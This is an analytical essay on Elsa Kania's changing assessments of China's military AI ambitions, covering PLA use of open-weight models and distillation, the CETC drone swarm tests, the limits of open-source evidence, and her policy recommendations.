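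Downloadable models ease the PLA's talent shortage considerably because the hardest part of the work, designing and training the model, is already done. A competent team of ordinary software engineers can install a model and connect it to a unit's files. The May request was for a model that writes software, which would also do some of the work of the programmers the PLA finds hard to recruit.

Another shortcut for Chinese military researchers is distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in this way. The resulting specialised models can run locally without vast computing resources (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic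 AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026), so distillation also reduces the effect of the chip shortage.

The PLA still needs people who can tell whether a model is good enough for a military task. An engineer can install DeepSeek in an afternoon without knowing how often it will misread an intelligence report. The testing problems in the CSET study would apply here too, and a chatbot may make them worse because it writes its mistakes as fluently as its correct answers.

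The shortage of military data matters more for some tasks than for others. Military medical records and office documents resemble civilian ones, so a commercial model has already learned most of what it needs. The same is true of hacking, because military and civilian computers run much of the same software and much code is public. The joint report's foreword cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to an American model that was held back from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The obstacles Kania described may now hold the PLA back least in cyber operations.

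Intelligence analysis is harder. Recorded Future, a security company, judges in its study *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA is probably prioritizing models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks, because general-purpose models have limitations in that work. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular job, and the best examples are in the PLA's own files. Running the model on an isolated network helps keep those files secret, since they needn't leave the building. But if every headquarters adapts its own copy on its own network, the old divisions between services will remain.

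A language model could help the imaginary frigate in small ways, such as transcribing old paper logs, writing code to convert files to a common format, or drafting a first set of labels for an operator to correct. It can't supply recordings of foreign submarines that the navy never made, or get another fleet to share its own.

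## How Kania balanced the threat against the limits

Kania judged that outsiders shouldn't dismiss the PLA's ambitions for AI, but that it remained to be seen whether the PLA could realise them. The speeches, institutes and research projects are reasons to take the ambitions seriously, while the PLA's trouble with data, talent, training and doctrine is a reason to doubt whether it can achieve them. RUSI's public summary of Kania's article covers only the ambition, describing a military that is "pursuing" innovation by investing in new technology.

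Kania told Gady that she began this research because she thought American national security officials consistently underestimated Chinese ambitions and progress. Later she also worried about "fatalism", in which Americans overestimated the PLA and forgot its weaknesses. A government may be caught unprepared in a war if it underestimates a rival, or spend years preparing for weapons that don't work if it overestimates one.

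The PLA's weaknesses can also be dangerous. In her 2020 paper on "AI weapons", Kania warned that the PLA might rush to deploy systems that were unsafe, untested or unreliable in real conditions. A poorly tested Chinese drone would be less useful in a planned attack but more likely to fire on the wrong ship in peacetime.

### What open sources can establish

Kania's first long study of the subject, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), drew on Chinese media reports, government plans, academic articles and technical publications. She called it a baseline, not a comprehensive account, and cautioned that writing about "the PLA" did not mean its leaders agreed. The PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy at the time, and in 2020 she noted that the Central Military Commission had still not released one. Anyone reading a Chinese officer's article on AI therefore has to work out whether it reflects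 the high command's views or only his own.

At UN talks in April 2018, Chinese diplomats said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they defined these weapons narrowly. A weapon had to be lethal, act without any human control during its whole task, be impossible to stop, attack indiscriminately, and teach itself abilities beyond what people expected. Kania pointed out that no military seems interested in a weapon that nobody can switch off. The proposed ban would not have covered the weapons that most militaries, including the PLA, are developing.

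By late 2016 China had filed 15,745 AI patent applications, the second-highest total in the world, and had already overtaken the United States in the number of publications on deep learning. Kania warned that quality need not rise as fast as quantity. She gave more weight to contests, in which organisers score every entrant's program on the same task. Chinese teams dominated ImageNet, a well-known contest in recognising objects in photographs, in 2016 and 2017. In November 2017 the Chinese company Yitu came first in a face-recognition challenge run by an American intelligence research agency. These results are fairly strong evidence of civilian skill because foreigners did the scoring, but they provide little evidence about military use.

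In 2016 the missile maker CASIC held a contest closer to the PLA's needs, asking companies and universities to classify radar targets using AI. Kania describes it as the Chinese defence industry's first major event of this kind. CASIC evidently wanted outside help with targeting, and a contest was a sensible way to look for it, but the contest is not evidence that any of the winning software was used in a missile.

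Exhibitions are the least informative about AI, because a drone that flies itself looks the same as one flown remotely. At a defence show in September 2018, a Chinese shipbuilder displayed JARI, an unmanned warship reportedly meant for both the PLA Navy and foreign buyers. Visitors could see its hull and weapons but not how much its software could do without human control. Sales material has the same problem, because advertising autonomy mainly shows that the seller expects customers to want it. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese firms were selling drones advertised as capable of "full autonomy".

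Kania thought Chinese sources could either overstate or understate the PLA's capabilities. Reports in state media might be meant to mislead foreigners, while the PLA's real capabilities very likely went well beyond what anyone could learn from open sources. Discounting everything the Chinese publish would correct for some of the propaganda, but it would also make the secret programmes even easier to overlook.

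Researchers now have better material than she had in 2017. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests are more specific than speeches about future war. Like the notices that mention DeepSeek, however, they show what PLA offices want rather than what they have. RAND (2026) also relied on PLA publications and statements, so the basic method has changed little.

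### The CETC swarm tests

Between 2016 and 2018, the state-owned defence electronics company CETC flew swarms of 67, then 119, then 200 fixed-wing drones. Such tests were among the most impressive public signs of Chinese progress. Kania's standard of evidence is easy to apply to them, though she doesn't analyse them in the way that follows.

In a swarm, the drones exchange positions and headings by radio, and each adjusts its own course to stay near its neighbours without hitting them, so the operator doesn't have to steer every aircraft. Avoiding collisions is harder for fixed-wing drones because they can't stop and hover when another gets too close. The number of possible collisions also grows faster than the swarm. Among 67 drones there are 2,211 pairs that could collide, and among 200 there are 19,900, so tripling the number of drones multiplied the pairs by nine. If every drone had to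 communicate with every other, radio traffic would grow similarly. Designers usually avoid this by having each drone follow only the few nearest to it.

CETC demonstrated that it could keep 200 small aircraft in coordinated flight and that it was improving quickly. But a video can't show how much of the coordination happened in the air, because drones following routes planned in advance could look very similar.

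The tests also don't show how the drones would perform under attack. An enemy would jam the radio links and satellite navigation signals, and drones that lose both may scatter or collide. Some designs can keep going by using cameras or estimating their position from speed and heading, but a display in friendly airspace doesn't show whether CETC's drones could. Flying in formation also doesn't require the drones to find a target, agree on which of them should attack it, or check whether they hit it.

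Company engineers can spend weeks preparing for a drone test, but a PLA unit would have to move the drones by truck, launch them in bad weather and repair them with whatever parts it had. The PLA would need regulations on who may order an attack and how to keep the swarm clear of friendly helicopters and artillery fire. It would also need to buy far more than 200 drones, since a swarm will lose many each time it attacks defended targets.

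For these reasons, a fourth test with 500 drones would be less useful evidence than a report of an ordinary brigade flying 50 while a "blue force" jammed them. Repeat orders for the same model would also be useful evidence, because they would suggest that somebody had used the first batch and wanted more.

The tests still matter. Kania suggested in 2017 that the PLA might use swarms to saturate the defences of American aircraft carriers. Saturation doesn't require very sophisticated drones. If a ship can shoot down 60 before it runs out of time or ammunition, and 200 arrive together, 140 get through. Small drones would need something to carry them within range, which is a serious problem in the Pacific, but one that engineers know how to work on.

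### Her judgement from 2017 to 2025

Kania sounded most alarmed in 2017, when she wrote that the US military had to recognise the PLA's "emergence as a true peer competitor" and prepare for a future without technological predominance. But she also said China still lagged in the most advanced research and was seriously short of skilled people. LinkedIn data from early that year showed about 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China, though the real gap was probably smaller because fewer Chinese professionals used LinkedIn.

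Kania changed her mind about whether the PLA would take humans "out of the loop", which means letting a weapon choose and attack targets without a person's approval. In 2017 she thought the PLA might be less reluctant to do this than the American military, but by 2020 she found no clear evidence that it was more inclined to do so than other militaries. She expected it to keep people involved in the near term, largely because the technology wasn't reliable enough. She was also fairly sure that Xi Jinping would keep decisions on nuclear weapons for himself. The later view is better supported, because the earlier one relied on a general expectation that legal and ethical concerns would constrain China less, and by 2020 she had read Chinese officers who were debating human control in a practical way.

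In her interview with Gady at the end of December 2019, Kania wouldn't name a leader in military AI. The American military still appeared to be ahead overall, but she thought different countries might lead in different uses. The United States could do best in cyber operations, for example, and China in hypersonic weapons that steer themselves. She expected AI to change warfare gradually at first and perhaps radically much later. She said it was "far too soon to call this" and invited Gady to ask again in a couple of years.

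Her April 2020 paper applied a stricter test, based on the PLA's official dictionary, which in 2011 defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition, although several systems came close in capability. Using the PLA's own definition was a good choice because almost any guided missile could otherwise count as an AI weapon. Missiles that recognise targets automatically existed before the current enthusiasm for AI.

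Her article "Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs" appeared online in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on 12 May 2021, according to Erickson (2021). She again wrote about the PLA's aim, which was to overtake the US military and not merely equal it. In the notes, she cited an instructor at an army command college who predicted that AI would change the rules of war, but added that she didn't consider his view official. It mattered to her because similar ideas kept recurring in more authoritative sources. Recurrence is a reasonable test of a view's importance, but officers also repeat phrases that come into fashion after the leader uses them.

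By July 2025, Kania was more willing to say that China had made progress. Minnich (2025), in *China's Military Bet on the Future*, reports an interview in which she said there was "hype, yes—but also real progress", and that the truth varied by technology and capability. She said much of what appeared in open sources was still aspirational, but the PLA could manufacture unmanned systems at scale and had started to put them into operation. In drones, she thought "the balance may be tilting in China's favor". She was also more positive about military-civil fusion than in 2019, and saw greater success in helping start-ups sell to the PLA.

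The claim about drones is more concrete than most of her earlier claims, partly because factories and aircraft are easier to count than software. It is also narrower than it may sound, because a country can lead in the number of drones even if the AI inside them is ordinary.

### The "AI arms race" and her advice

In 2017 Kania had warned that competition in military AI could produce "destabilizing arms race dynamics". Yet she told Gady that she was "absolutely exhausted" by talk of an AI arms race. Her main objection was that AI is a set of techniques, not a weapons system. These techniques can go into a missile, a warehouse or a medical scanner, so countries can't compare their stocks of AI as they would compare warheads. American and Chinese researchers also still worked together a great deal, and she thought the label distracted from long-term economic competition.

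The two statements don't contradict each other, because Kania didn't deny that there was a military rivalry. Still, in 2017 she had come close to using the phrase she later tired of. Her later position is more useful for policy. In a race over warheads, the obvious response to a rival's build-up is to build more warheads, but if China has more AI patents, it isn't clear what the Pentagon should buy.

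Kania recommended investing in American innovation. In 2017 she called for funding research and educating and attracting talented people. In 2020 she added more mundane tasks for the US military, such as connecting separate databases, updating its computers and recruiting people with technical skills. The PLA faces many similar problems. Her advice suits an uncertain threat because most of the spending would be worthwhile even if the PLA's plans failed. She also worried that hostility to immigration and scientific expertise was wasting an American advantage.

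Kania made two further recommendations for dealing with the uncertainty. She wanted the government to translate far more Chinese military and technical writing and to train more linguists. She also advised care in announcing new American programmes, since the Third Offset Strategy may have led China to redouble its efforts. Announcements meant to deter the PLA could instead help its reformers secure funding.

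Kania argued for talks on AI safety because of the risk of accidents. More complex systems tend to fail in unexpected ways, and outsiders can't readily verify how autonomous a weapon is. If a Chinese drone rammed an American patrol aircraft, the Americans would have to decide within hours whether someone had ordered it, and the Chinese might not know at first either. Kania recalled that false alarms had nearly caused catastrophe during the Cold War.

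Kania proposed starting with unofficial meetings of experts, known as Track 2, then holding mixed meetings of experts and officials, and finally formal government talks. Participants could discuss how to test complex systems and how to communicate after an accident. This proposal conflicts slightly with her wish to stay ahead of China, because advice that makes a Chinese weapon safer may also make it more effective. That risk is probably worth taking to share general testing principles, but much less so to share detailed results.

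### Speculative writing and the problem of measurement

In his 2018 study *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, called Chinese academic writing on AI and the revolution in military affairs "largely abstract and speculative" (quoted in Shephard Media's *Deciphering China’s AI militarisation*). That poses a difficulty for anyone who relies on Chinese military literature. Ding's study came out a year before Kania's article, so he was not replying to it. But both knew the debate well, and they testified on the same panel in June 2019 (agenda in USCC's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion*, 2019).

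Ding's description fits a lot of what PLA authors publish. A prediction that machines will one day outpace human commanders, for example, is not evidence that anyone has built such a machine. But Ding's description weakens Kania's position less than it otherwise would, because she mostly used this literature to show what the PLA hoped for and judged its progress from other evidence, such as research projects and contests.

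Speculative writing can also prove important. In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet officers predicted a military revolution based on sensors, computers and precision weapons. They were broadly right, but the Soviet Union lacked the electronics industry to carry it out, and the United States showed what such weapons could do in the 1991 Gulf War. China's technology industry is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was, so the Soviet example is only partly reassuring.

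Another possible response is to prepare for the worst without waiting for better evidence. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Noon and a colleague find it unclear whether China is about to achieve a military revolution or is "merely stumbling along" behind earlier American ideas. They argue that studying the PLA's efforts can improve American preparedness whatever China's progress. This approach works for cheap, general measures, such as training troops to cope with deception, but less well for expensive ones. A navy choosing between more defences against swarms and more submarines needs some idea of whether the swarm threat is real.

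According to Nouwens, outsiders have no systematic and reliable access to information about the PLA's forces. They can at least observe some unmanned vehicles, but the next step PLA researchers describe is AI for command and control, which they consider important and still distant. This would be software inside a headquarters, which satellites couldn't photograph. The PLA may therefore become harder to assess as its use of AI grows more ambitious.

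Nouwens suggests watching China's civilian economy instead. If Chinese companies successfully adopt AI for comparable decisions, their success could be a proxy for the PLA's likely progress towards AI-enabled command. A logistics firm that let software redirect thousands of lorries during a flood would be a good case to study. Failure there would be more informative than success, because software that couldn't cope with accurate data and no enemy would be very unlikely to manage a battle. Even if it did cope, the PLA would still have to make it work while an opponent jammed its links and fed it false targets.
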